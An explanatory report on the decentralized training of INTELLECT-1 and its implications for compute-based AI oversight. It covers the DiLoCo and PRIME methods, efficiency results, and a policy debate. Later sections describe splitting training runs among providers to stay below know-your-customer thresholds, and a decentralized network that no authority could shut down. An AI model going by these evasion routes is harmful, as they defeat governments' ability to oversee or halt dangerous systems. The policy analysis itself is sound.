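# INTELLECT-1 and the Challenge of Decentralized Training to Compute Governance

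## Compute-based oversight and low-communication training before INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 is a language model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers (also called weights) that a model learns from data. The startup Prime Intellect trained it in October and November 2024 on machines that 30 separate parties contributed from three continents. The machines exchanged results over ordinary internet links. This is an example of decentralized training, in which several independent parties pool their hardware to train one model over the internet.

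INTELLECT-1 was small even for its day, but it matters to AI policy because of where the machines that trained it were located and who owned them. Many proposals for overseeing advanced AI rely on compute governance, which means tracking, limiting or setting conditions on the chips and computation that developers use. Most of these proposals assumed that powerful models are trained at a few large sites that a regulator can find. That assumption had a solid engineering basis, but by mid-2024 researchers had begun to weaken it.

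### Why compute looked like a good lever

Developing advanced AI takes data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but chips are physical goods that must be manufactured and delivered. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, bases its case on this difference. Governments can detect large-scale training because it takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, usually packed into data centers that draw a lot of power. They can also keep chips from particular buyers, count them, and measure what each can do. They have few companies to monitor, since a handful of firms, at some stages only one, dominate the design and manufacture of the chips and of the machines that make them.

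One resulting proposal is know-your-customer rules for cloud companies, which would require firms renting out large amounts of compute to find out who is renting it. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that compute-based oversight has limits, because better algorithms and chips keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires, and some specialized systems never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. But they argue that as long as more compute keeps producing more capability, the most capable models will come from a few actors whom governments can watch.

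Training compute is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, used to train a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. For a language model, a good estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

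A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, it costs little to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Thresholds also avoid burdening small firms. Compute loosely tracks capability, because a model's prediction error falls predictably as training compute grows. But Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They therefore argue that crossing a threshold should trigger notification and testing, and that the test results should determine which safeguards a model needs.

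### Two American rules at 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 put this reasoning into practice. The order (Federal Register, 2023) set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the long paper that Heim and colleagues summarize, no publicly known model had reached the 10^26 threshold by early 2024. Performing that many operations would take 40,000 A100 chips about three months at their theoretical peak speed, and real training runs fall well short of that speed.

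The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. A cluster counted if it could perform 10^20 operations per second and its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and linked at over 100 gigabits per second. Such a cluster would need just under 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. Another clause required the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Until the department wrote its own definition, that clause covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a single-site cluster of the same kind.

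So a developer's own duty to report did not depend on where the chips were, but the two duties that would have let the government check on developers, through cluster owners and cloud companies, depended on location. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), before any of these duties could be seriously tested.

California's legislature chose the same threshold in 2024. Its bill SB 1047, recorded in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that compute cost more than $100 million. The bill also had know-your-customer rules for customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. The cluster's operator had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut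 down the customer's machines promptly. The bill dropped the requirement that a cluster be in one building but still required data-center networking above 100 gigabits per second.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to a rule based on cost and the number of computations when smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He did not mention where training took place. Compute thresholds remained in the EU AI Act and appeared in California's later SB 53.

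### Why training stayed in one place

Developers placed their chips close together to cut the losses from communication between machines, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains in a footnote, rather than to make the chips easy to inspect.

The usual way to spread training over many machines is data-parallel training. Each machine, or small group of machines, holds a full copy of the model and processes a different slice of the data. From its slice it computes a gradient, which has one number per parameter giving the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's error. The machines then run a communication procedure called all-reduce, which gives each of them the average of all the gradients. They all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. This exchange happens at every step, and the next step can't start until it finishes.

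For a model with 10 billion parameters, the gradients at 32 bits each take up 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits. Links between servers in a data center run at up to 3.2 terabits per second (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*), so one transfer takes a tenth of a second. Over a good internet connection of 1 gigabit per second, it takes 320 seconds, more than five minutes. Assuming one transfer per step and no overhead, transfers over 100,000 steps would take under three hours in the data center and about a year over the internet.

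Training is much slower for bigger models on household connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

### Exchanging less often

Workers can communicate less by sending fewer bits or by sending them less often. The second approach has a long history in machine learning, where it is called local SGD. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic training method, in which the machine computes a gradient on a random sample of the data and takes a small step against it. In local SGD, each worker takes H of these steps on its own before the workers average their weights. This is ordinary data-parallel training when H is 1, but if H equals the length of the whole run, the workers train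 separate models and average them once at the end.

Practitioners had used the trick for years before anyone had a good account of when it works.

Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, proved that local SGD needs no more gradient computations than the standard method, up to constant factors, on convex problems, whose error surface is a single smooth bowl. The number of exchanges can fall by a factor of as much as the square root of the number of steps.

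The proof also shows why H cannot grow without limit. Averaging gradients from many workers helps because their random errors cancel, but this works only if the workers computed them at nearly the same point. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and Stich's upper bound on their average squared distance from the common mean is 4η²G²H², where η is the step size and G limits the size of the gradients, so doubling H quadruples the bound.

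The guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, because their error surface is not convex. It has many valleys, and two copies that settle in different valleys may each perform well while the average of their weights performs badly. Most earlier work had kept H at 20 or below, which still requires far too much communication for training over the internet.

### DiLoCo

Google DeepMind researchers pushed H into the hundreds. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo* (short for Distributed Low-Communication training), kept the local steps and changed what happens at the exchange. One round goes like this:

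1. Every worker starts from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Worker i trains alone on its own share of the data for H inner steps, 500 in the main experiments, and ends at weights θᵢ. It uses AdamW, a standard optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Nothing crosses the network.
3. The worker subtracts its new weights from the old ones: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ. This difference is the pseudo-gradient. It plays the part of a gradient but sums up hundreds of steps of travel.
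4. The k workers average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k. This is the only exchange in the round.
5. An outer step updates the shared weights with Nesterov momentum, a method that keeps a running memory m of past updates. In its common form, with DiLoCo's settings, m ← 0.9m + Δ, and then θ ← θ − 0.7(Δ + 0.9m).

If a single weight starts at 1.00 and two workers finish at 0.90 and 0.94, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92. The first outer step, when m is still zero, moves it by 0.7 × 1.9 × 0.08, to about 0.894, which is past the average in the direction both workers moved. Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging and found it performed poorly. They suspect that Nesterov's correction suits pseudo-gradients that span hundreds of steps.

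The main experiment used a model with 150 million parameters and eight workers. After 24,000 ordinary steps, the workers ran 128 rounds of 500 inner steps. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training that used the same compute and communicated 500 times as often.

That comparison makes DiLoCo look slightly better than it is. The data-parallel run used its extra compute on a batch eight times larger, which is not the best use of data. A run that used the same compute for eight times as many updates reached 14.72, though it took eight times as long. DiLoCo speeds up training over poor connections, but uses some extra compute to do so.

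The method tolerated infrequent and unreliable communication surprisingly well. Increasing the number of inner steps from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. When each worker's pseudo-gradient had a 50 percent chance of being lost in every round, perplexity rose by at most 2.1 percent. The workers' pseudo-gradients also pointed in more similar directions when the inner runs were longer, perhaps because long runs average out the noise, so the drift that theory warns about was milder than one might expect.

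Increasing the number of DiLoCo workers from eight to 64 multiplied the compute by eight but improved perplexity by only 0.06. According to later measurements cited by Epoch AI, splitting a run among eight nodes has the same effect as a 1.5-fold cut in training compute. DiLoCo's largest test model had 400 million parameters, when leading models were about a thousand times larger.

### OpenDiLoCo

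In July 2024, Prime Intellect published a working implementation of Google's method in *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024). The implementation is built on Hivemind, an open-source library for training across unreliable machines. It has no master node, and a worker can drop out without stopping the run. The team also found that they could send pseudo-gradients at 16 bits instead of 32 with no noticeable harm, which halves the traffic.

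They repeated the 150-million-parameter experiment, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on four workers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The two low-communication runs at 1.1 billion parameters differ only in H, so their perplexities in the table are directly comparable. The other figures are comparable only within a row, since the models and settings differ.

| Experiment | Workers | Inner steps (H) | One worker alone | Data-parallel, same compute | Low-communication |
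|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, 150M | 8 | 500 | 16.23 | 15.30 | 15.02 |
| OpenDiLoCo, 150M | 8 | 500 | 16.17 | 13.68 | 13.73 |
| OpenDiLoCo, 1.1B | 4 | 125 | 11.85 | 10.52 | 10.76 |
| OpenDiLoCo, 1.1B | 4 | 500 | 11.85 | 10.52 | 11.14 |

The replication succeeded, but the eight-worker run matched data-parallel training only at the very end of its 88,000 steps and was clearly worse halfway through. At 1.1 billion parameters, the gap did not close. Jaghouar and colleagues attributed the weaker result at H = 500 to the larger batch and shorter run, which meant that the workers synchronized a quarter as often for the same amount of text.

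The next test was over real distances, with four workers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware training the 1.1-billion-parameter model over links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. They repeatedly trained alone for about 67.5 minutes, then spent about 300 seconds exchanging updates. Communication took up 6.9 percent of the time. If they had exchanged gradients after every step at the same speed, they would have spent about 97 percent of the time waiting.

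However, the intercontinental run used H = 500, the setting with the worse perplexity. At H = 125, communication over the same links would have taken roughly 23 percent of the time, so OpenDiLoCo had not yet shown both low waiting time and near-standard quality at this size. The four-worker experiments at 1.1 billion parameters each used about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 1/40,000 of the American threshold. Three months later, Prime Intellect began training a model nine times the size.

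## How INTELLECT-1 was trained and what was measured

The run lasted 42 days, from October 10 to November 22, 2024. The 10-billion-parameter model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 25 times as much as each of the earlier 1.1-billion-parameter experiments used, and about 1/1,700 of the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

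Apart from the network, INTELLECT-1's design was ordinary. Prime Intellect used Meta's Llama 3 8B architecture with more layers. Just over half the training data was web text selected for educational value, a fifth was code, and the rest was other web text and mathematics. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, stayed constant for most of the run, so the team could decide late how long to train, depending on how much compute people contributed.

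The run started with four nodes and grew to at most 14. Each node was a server with eight H100 chips, so the run used 112 chips at its peak. The servers were in up to eight data centers across five countries in North America, Europe and Asia. The 30 contributors took turns. They included companies such as Hugging Face and Arcee AI, and individuals whom Jaghouar and colleagues thank only by their online handles.

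Control of the training run was centralized, even though the compute was spread across different owners and locations. Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT–1*, invited anyone to contribute, but through the company's own platform. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) classifies the run as permissioned, meaning that only approved participants could join. All nodes connected through one shared virtual private network (VPN), and a master store tracked which nodes were active, whereas OpenDiLoCo had worked without a master node.

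### How PRIME divided the work

Prime Intellect's training software, PRIME, used one method inside each node and another between nodes.

Training a model of this size takes more memory than one chip has. PRIME therefore split the weights, gradients and optimizer state into eight shards, one per chip. The chips fetched each other's shards whenever a calculation needed them. This required constant communication, all of it over the fast links inside the server.

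PRIME used DiLoCo between nodes, with 100 inner steps per round, which took about 38 minutes. The server kept a copy of the last shared weights in its ordinary memory and computed the pseudo-gradient there, so the outer step used no H100 memory. The calculation added only 5 to 10 seconds per round. Each chip then exchanged results only with the chips in other nodes that held the same shard. Prime Intellect reports that running these exchanges in parallel over separate connections made transfers up to eight times faster on some nodes.

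The nodes exchanged pseudo-gradients using a ring all-reduce, in which they form a circle and each node sends data only to the next. The data goes around once to build up the sums and again to deliver them to every node, so each node sends almost twice the size of the pseudo-gradient, however many nodes there are. The slowest link limits the speed of the whole exchange.

PRIME therefore measured the bandwidth between nodes and looked for the ring whose slowest link was as fast as possible. If w(u,v) is the bandwidth from node u to node v, the software searched for the ring C that maximizes

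min w(u,v) over all links (u,v) in C.

For example, four links of 1 gigabit per second make a better ring than three links of 4 gigabits and one of 0.2. The team had to keep measuring throughout the run, because it found in the first few days that a fast connection could suddenly slow down for no apparent reason.

### Where the 400-fold saving comes from

PRIME also shrank each message by quantizing the pseudo-gradient, sending each number in 8 bits instead of 32. For each block of numbers, it calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, then divided the range from μ − 6σ to μ + 6σ into 256 equal buckets, so that 8 bits could identify each number's bucket. The receiving node replaced each bucket number with the average of the original values in that bucket.

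To keep rounding errors from building up, each node converted the numbers it received back to 32 bits, added its own values at full precision, and rounded again only for the next transmission. In smaller tests, Prime Intellect saw no effect from the rounding on the model's error. It did not publish a 32-bit run at 10 billion parameters for comparison.

The saving in traffic is the product of two factors:

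- Exchanging once every 100 steps instead of every step cuts traffic 100-fold.
- Sending 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts it another fourfold, for a total of 400.

Prime Intellect also advertised a 2,000-fold reduction in communication (500 × 4), but that figure comes from smaller experiments with 500 inner steps, a setting INTELLECT-1 did not use. The 400-fold figure assumes a comparison with 32-bit gradients. Compared with a conventional run that exchanges 16-bit gradients, the reduction would be 200-fold.

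Jaghouar and colleagues describe 100 steps per round as a conservative choice, which is reasonable given the poorer results at 500 steps in the earlier 1.1-billion-parameter experiments. However, the nodes spent 17 percent of their time communicating, compared with the roughly 4 percent they would have spent with 500 steps per round on the same global network.

### Nodes that joined, left and crashed

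Every node sent a heartbeat signal to the master store every two seconds. If six seconds passed without one, PRIME removed the node from the group. A node that left on purpose sent a final message so that the others did not have to wait. If a node failed during an exchange, the remaining nodes retried it without that node.

A new node first had to download the current model directly from another node. The team tried letting the other nodes keep training during the download, after which the newcomer joined the next exchange with a pseudo-gradient of zero. This worked, but the newcomer's error rose slightly in its first steps. The team chose instead to pause the whole run for 30 to 60 minutes whenever nodes joined, which was acceptable because new nodes arrived only every few days.

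The run grew from four nodes to 14, and gradual changes caused no visible trouble. But when four of 12 nodes dropped out at once, training became so unstable that the team returned to a saved checkpoint. Losing a third of the nodes together was evidently harder to handle than the random losses in the original DiLoCo experiments, where a small model still trained well with half of all pseudo-gradients missing.

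The process also needed more human labor than the description of heartbeats and automatic removal suggests. Five months after the release, some of the same engineers acknowledged in *Prime Collective Communications Library* (Keiblinger, Sieg and colleagues, 2025) that the run's networking had required heavy manual intervention and manual steps to bring in each node.

### How much time went to communication

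Jaghouar and colleagues report two measures of efficiency. Compute utilization is the share of time the nodes were not communicating with each other. Model FLOPS utilization (MFU) is the rate of useful training operations as a share of the chips' theoretical maximum.

| Setting | Median all-reduce time | Compute utilization | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication between nodes | none | 100% | 43.3% |
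| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The last row is easy to check. A round of 100 inner steps took 38 minutes, or 2,280 seconds, and the exchange took 469 seconds. Utilization was therefore 2,280 / (2,280 + 469), or 83 percent. Multiplying the 43.3 percent MFU by 0.83 gives 35.9 percent, which matches the table apart from rounding.

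Other statements about the run are more favorable. At launch, Prime Intellect announced 98 percent utilization and exchanges of under a minute. In one passage, the final technical report puts communication at 2 to 10 percent of training time, but its measurements for the global setting give 17 percent. Those measurements use the median exchange time, so they don't reflect the slowest exchanges, some of which took twice as long. The report also gives an average of about 10 minutes for global exchanges, which would mean 79 percent utilization.

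Distance was only part of the reason for the delays. An 8-bit pseudo-gradient for 10 billion parameters takes up 10 gigabytes, so in a ring each node sends nearly 20 gigabytes. Sending that much in 469 seconds requires only about 0.3 gigabits per second. Jaghouar and colleagues identified the VPN as a bottleneck, especially between continents, but they needed it because their communication library, Gloo, works only on private networks.

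Keiblinger and colleagues later wrote replacement software for use over the public internet. In one test, 18 cloud machines in North America and Europe combined about 8.6 gigabytes per machine in 11 seconds. These machines had a premium network connection, so volunteers' servers might not match that speed. Still, the test suggests that the 382 seconds in the transatlantic setting came more from the limits of the 2024 software and connections than from any limit inherent in training across an ocean.

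### What happened to the other days

Compute utilization compares the time spent on calculation with the time spent on communication in a normal round. It leaves out crashes, restarts, pauses for new nodes and any downtime. The technical report does not total these losses, but its figures allow a rough estimate.

The final phase of training began at step 74,700, about 80 percent of the way through. That implies about 93,400 steps in all, or 934 rounds of 100 steps each. At 38 minutes per round, computation would take 24.6 days, or 59 percent of the 42-day run. Exchanges at the global median of 469 seconds would add another five days.

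So about 12 days remain. Thirty one-hour pauses would account for little more than one day, and saving a checkpoint to disk took only a minute. The rest of the time may have gone to failed exchanges, outages, work repeated after the restart, or slow machines.

This estimate assumes that the 80 percent refers to steps, that every round took 38 minutes, and that the step count excludes work the team had to redo. If some nodes were slower, part of the missing time was spent on computation. But the gap is wide enough that 83 percent is a poor guide to how long a run like this takes in total.

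Each node processed 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or about 1 million tokens. At that rate, processing 1 trillion tokens in 93,400 steps would take about 10 nodes on average, or some 80 chips.

### How good the model was

Prime Intellect released the model on November 29, 2024, under a license that lets anyone use and modify it, according to the model card, *INTELLECT 1 Instruct* (2024). Jaghouar and colleagues compared the base model, before any training to follow instructions, with models that other developers had trained in the usual way. The table shows the closest comparisons. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional fields, and random guessing scores 25 percent. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. The compute figures are estimates, calculated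 as 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Model | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1 trillion | 4.2 × 10^22 | 35.1 | 78.2 | 50.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 | 37.5 | 72.3 | 52.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9 | 81.1 | 56.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 45.3 | 78.6 | 54.1 |

INTELLECT-1 is clearly a working language model, but it isn't an especially good one for its compute. Its size is halfway between those of two original LLaMA models, which Meta released in early 2023. It scores below the midpoints of their results, which are 41.0 on MMLU, 79.6 on HellaSwag and 53.3 on ARC-Challenge, even though its training data is newer. When Lidin and colleagues retested it without worked examples, it scored 32.7 on MMLU, compared with 41.7 for LLaMA2-7B.

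Epoch AI's assessment is more favorable. It estimates from the published results that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on Epoch's general capability index, close to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a smaller model from the same period trained with a similar amount of compute.

A later version of INTELLECT-1, which Arcee AI helped train to follow instructions, scored 49.9 on MMLU. But that training took place after the distributed run and used outputs from Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger Meta model, so the score provides little evidence about training over the internet.

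None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of decentralized training, because the models differ in their data, size and design. Doing so would require a second 10-billion-parameter model trained in one data center with the same data and settings, and Prime Intellect published no such run. *INTELLECT-1 Release* nevertheless claims performance comparable to that of ordinary data-parallel training at this scale.

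### The learning penalty

Even at 100 percent utilization, a distributed run may improve the model less than a centralized run would with the same computation, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges.

The most closely matched comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training comes from Google. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) trained models with both methods on the same number of tokens and tuned the settings separately for each. They measured loss, the model's prediction error on text it has not seen. With eight copies of the model, DiLoCo's loss was 3.9 percent higher than data-parallel training's at 35 million parameters and 1.1 percent higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 0.2 percent lower with two copies and 0.3 percent higher with four. They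 did not test eight copies at that size.

These percentages look tiny, but loss falls so slowly with scale that small differences take a lot of compute to make up. These results are the source of the 1.5-fold compute penalty that Epoch AI gives for eight nodes. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to their data shows roughly where that number comes from. For a model with N parameters and M copies, the loss is about

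L = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116.

Going from one copy to eight multiplies the loss by 8^0.0116, or 1.024. To cancel that 2.4 percent increase, the model must be about 1.28 times larger. In these experiments the number of tokens grew in proportion to model size, so compute rises by a factor of 1.28 squared, or about 1.6.

It's hard to say whether INTELLECT-1's penalty was larger or smaller than this. The penalty shrinks in larger models. At 2.4 billion parameters, the measured gap between one copy and eight is equivalent to a factor of only about 1.35, and INTELLECT-1 was four times that size. But it had up to 14 nodes and exchanged results every 100 steps, while the main Google experiments exchanged them every 30. Each added node also increased the data per step, whereas Google's team kept the total fixed and divided it among the copies.

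*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), a later academic study, found that DiLoCo's loss rose with more workers and with longer gaps between synchronizations. When eight workers trained a model of 178 million parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 2.4 percent higher than that of data-parallel training. The difference was 4.3 percent with 16 workers and 16.5 percent with 128. With eight workers, lengthening the gap from 30 steps to 120 raised the loss by 0.9 percent. Horoi and colleagues reduced the difference at 128 workers to 9.7 percent by changing how the workers' updates are combined, but they tested no model above 1 billion parameters.

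The learning penalty comes on top of the time lost to communication. If Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 applied to INTELLECT-1, a global run at 83 percent utilization would take about 1.8 times as long as an ideal run on the same chips to produce an equally good model, even if no node crashed.

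## The argument that decentralized training weakens oversight, and the replies

INTELLECT-1 was a mediocre model, but it drew attention in AI policy for its training method. If developers can divide training among many sites, or strangers can pool their servers, governments may no longer be able to find powerful AI by looking for large data centers. People in AI governance were debating this before Prime Intellect's technical report appeared and continued through the first half of 2025.

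### Splitting a run between providers

Dean Ball, who writes the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued that decentralized training weakens oversight in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He already disliked compute thresholds for reasons unrelated to where training happens. Because compute keeps getting cheaper, he argued, a fixed threshold covers more and more small firms. If legislators raise the threshold to exempt those firms, it misses small models that now perform as well as big ones. Ball noted that eighteen months after GPT-4's launch, models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks.

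Dividing a run among sites creates a separate problem for know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which apply only to heavy users of compute. A customer who spread one run over enough facilities could stay below the threshold at each one.

Decentralized training threatens less of the regulatory scheme than the essay's title suggests, since a developer's own duty to report didn't depend on location. The regulator would lose the cloud company's independent record, which matters when a developer fails to report. Ball had less scrupulous developers in mind, and wasn't very worried about OpenAI or its main rivals hiding their runs.

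He also listed what was still unknown: whether a run could span data centers with different owners, how many sites could take part and how far apart they could be, and whether it would work across different kinds of chips. INTELLECT-1 soon gave partial answers at a small scale. It worked across owners and continents, but every node used the same kind of chip, so the last question stayed open. It also didn't evade any rule, since a run so far below the American threshold would have escaped notice in a single building too.

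Lennart Heim, a co-author of the main papers on compute governance, and fellow researcher Konstantin Pilz answered this worry in *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* (Transformer, 2025). Cloud companies already record how much computing power each client uses and how much data each client sends. If the companies shared these records through a government program, they could spot a customer who had split a large training run among them.

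Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are less confident. They call the practice compute structuring and think low-communication methods make it much more feasible, though they don't know how likely anyone is to try it. They agree that detection may be possible but expect it to be hard unless providers share information, and they think work on KYC and monitoring is too slow. Ball had expected the Commerce Department to finish its KYC rule, but President Trump revoked the order that called for it. Heim and Pilz's answer therefore depends on a program that governments would still have to build.

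### Owners of 5,000 chips and owners of 100

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discussed INTELLECT-1 in issue 393 of his newsletter, Import AI, four days after the model's release. He wrote that it is fairly easy to track who has 5,000 GPUs (the chips used for AI) on a cloud service but far harder to track everyone who has 100, and that distributed training would let those people train models too.

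But INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 chips, and someone with that many in one room could have trained it faster by ordinary methods. The run therefore showed that owners of eight chips each can together do the work of an owner of 100, who was already hard to track. It left open whether owners of 100 chips each can together do the work of an owner of 5,000.

Clark's inference extrapolates far beyond INTELLECT-1, as a rough calculation shows. INTELLECT-1 used about 80 chips on average for 42 days, or 3,360 chip-days including all the downtime, to perform 6 × 10^22 operations. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take 5.6 million chip-days, or six months for about 300 owners with 100 chips each. That assumes 300 sites would work together as efficiently as ten did, and the DiLoCo experiments with many workers suggest they wouldn't. Clark himself reported the lost efficiency and the modest benchmark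 scores, and noted that the model was much smaller than Meta's largest.

In response to this kind of worry, Heim and Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centers that could supply the compute for a leading model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. Heim and Pilz added that secret construction was unlikely, because even the smaller sites would be large and would need conspicuous new fiber-optic cables between them.

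INTELLECT-1 weakens the point about cables, since its nodes used existing internet connections. The point about ownership is stronger, because DiLoCo changes where the chips can be, but a developer still needs at least as many of them.

But this reply covers only the most compute-intensive models. A list of a dozen giants would have left out the people who lent servers to INTELLECT-1. Whether that matters depends on how much compute a dangerous model takes. If the amount falls far enough, as Ball's argument about efficiency implies it might, small pools of compute would be a concern, but anyone with a single small data center would be too, with or without decentralized training.

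Transformer raised another doubt, about reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Producing the attempts takes most of the computation and requires no exchange of gradients. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of these computations to weight updates at up to 1,000 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 in ordinary pre-training. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, they have less need for large sites and fast cables. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that the consequences were highly uncertain.

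### Pooling chips under export controls

Clark's other policy concern was export controls. He suggested that a company struggling to buy advanced chips, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, could form a coalition with others in the same position and train on their combined hardware. By April 2025, Clark (2025) was describing "loose federations of organizations" in *Import AI 409* as a possible new kind of AI developer, if their models proved good and economically valuable.

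Kryś and colleagues reply that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute without reducing how much they need. The largest cloud companies would keep their lead because they have the most chips and can adopt any useful technique a decentralized project invents. They therefore expect export controls to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

This seems right about total supply. A coalition can train one model on scattered chips, which helps if a country's stock is spread among many owners. But pooling doesn't increase that stock, and each chip contributes less because of waiting and the learning penalty. In an interview that Clark covered in the same issue of Import AI, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips. He estimated that Chinese developers needed four times the computing power to get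 comparable results.

INTELLECT-1 can't answer the question because its contributors already had H100s. But training it still required very fast links between the chips inside each server, and Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could focus more on this equipment and on the speed of the chips' memory.

### One company with many sites, or many parties

Some of the disagreement comes from using one name for two arrangements. Ball defined decentralized training as a developer training a model across several data centers. Clark meant groups of separate organizations. Kryś and colleagues proposed sorting training runs by the number of parties and the number of locations:

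| | One location | Several locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralized training, such as xAI's Grok 3 | Multi-datacenter training, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 |
| Several parties | No known example | Decentralized training, such as INTELLECT-1 |

They call multi-datacenter training "distributed training", a term other writers also use for decentralized training. They define decentralized training as training with no central coordinating entity, which is stricter than the criterion in their grid. INTELLECT-1 counts as decentralized on the grid but not under this definition, because Prime Intellect coordinated it. They acknowledge that no training system was yet fully decentralized.

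The distinction matters because the two arrangements may have opposite effects on the concentration of power. Multi-datacenter training helps the largest companies get around the limited electricity at any one site, so it probably strengthens their lead. It also leaves a known company in charge, which is the case where Heim and Pilz's reply is strongest. Decentralized training could instead let a wider range of people build capable models. Kryś and colleagues list it, along with better algorithms and more efficient chips, among the forces that may spread advanced AI.

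They expect this effect to matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stop doing so. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on MMLU than Meta's LLaMA2-7B, whose weights had been published more than a year earlier, so anyone who wanted a model of that ability could already download a better one. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralized training by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do, which was close to zero for INTELLECT-1.

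### Who could stop a run

Under some proposals for managing catastrophic risk, governments would preserve the ability to halt the training and use of a dangerous model. Publishing a model's weights makes this harder, but running a large model for many users still takes specialized hardware, most of it in data centers. Kryś and colleagues worry that a true peer-to-peer network, in which the nodes coordinate among themselves, would leave no obvious person to hold responsible or place to intervene.

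Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a decentralized training startup, had already called this worry the "no-off problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). He imagined a network that pays contributors with part-ownership of the model they train. The model would be split among the nodes so that nobody could take a complete copy, and people could use it only through the network.

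A few people can turn off the power to a data center. Long's network would keep running as long as enough nodes stayed online to hold the model. Stopping it would require all the participants to withdraw at about the same time and newcomers to stay away. The more useful the model became, the more money each participant would give up by leaving. A government might still wreck a training run by paying to submit bad updates, but a network that checked every contribution almost perfectly and with little computation would prevent this. Physically disrupting communications might then be the only way left to stop the network.

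Long calls this the most significant long-term risk of his proposal, yet he concludes that decentralization would lower overall risk. His reasons are that:

- the public would know the training data and methods, so it would be harder to plant hidden behavior in a model;
- nobody could privately strip out the safeguards, because nobody would hold all the weights;
- smaller companies and countries would share in ownership;
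- developers would race less if cooperation produced better models than competition.

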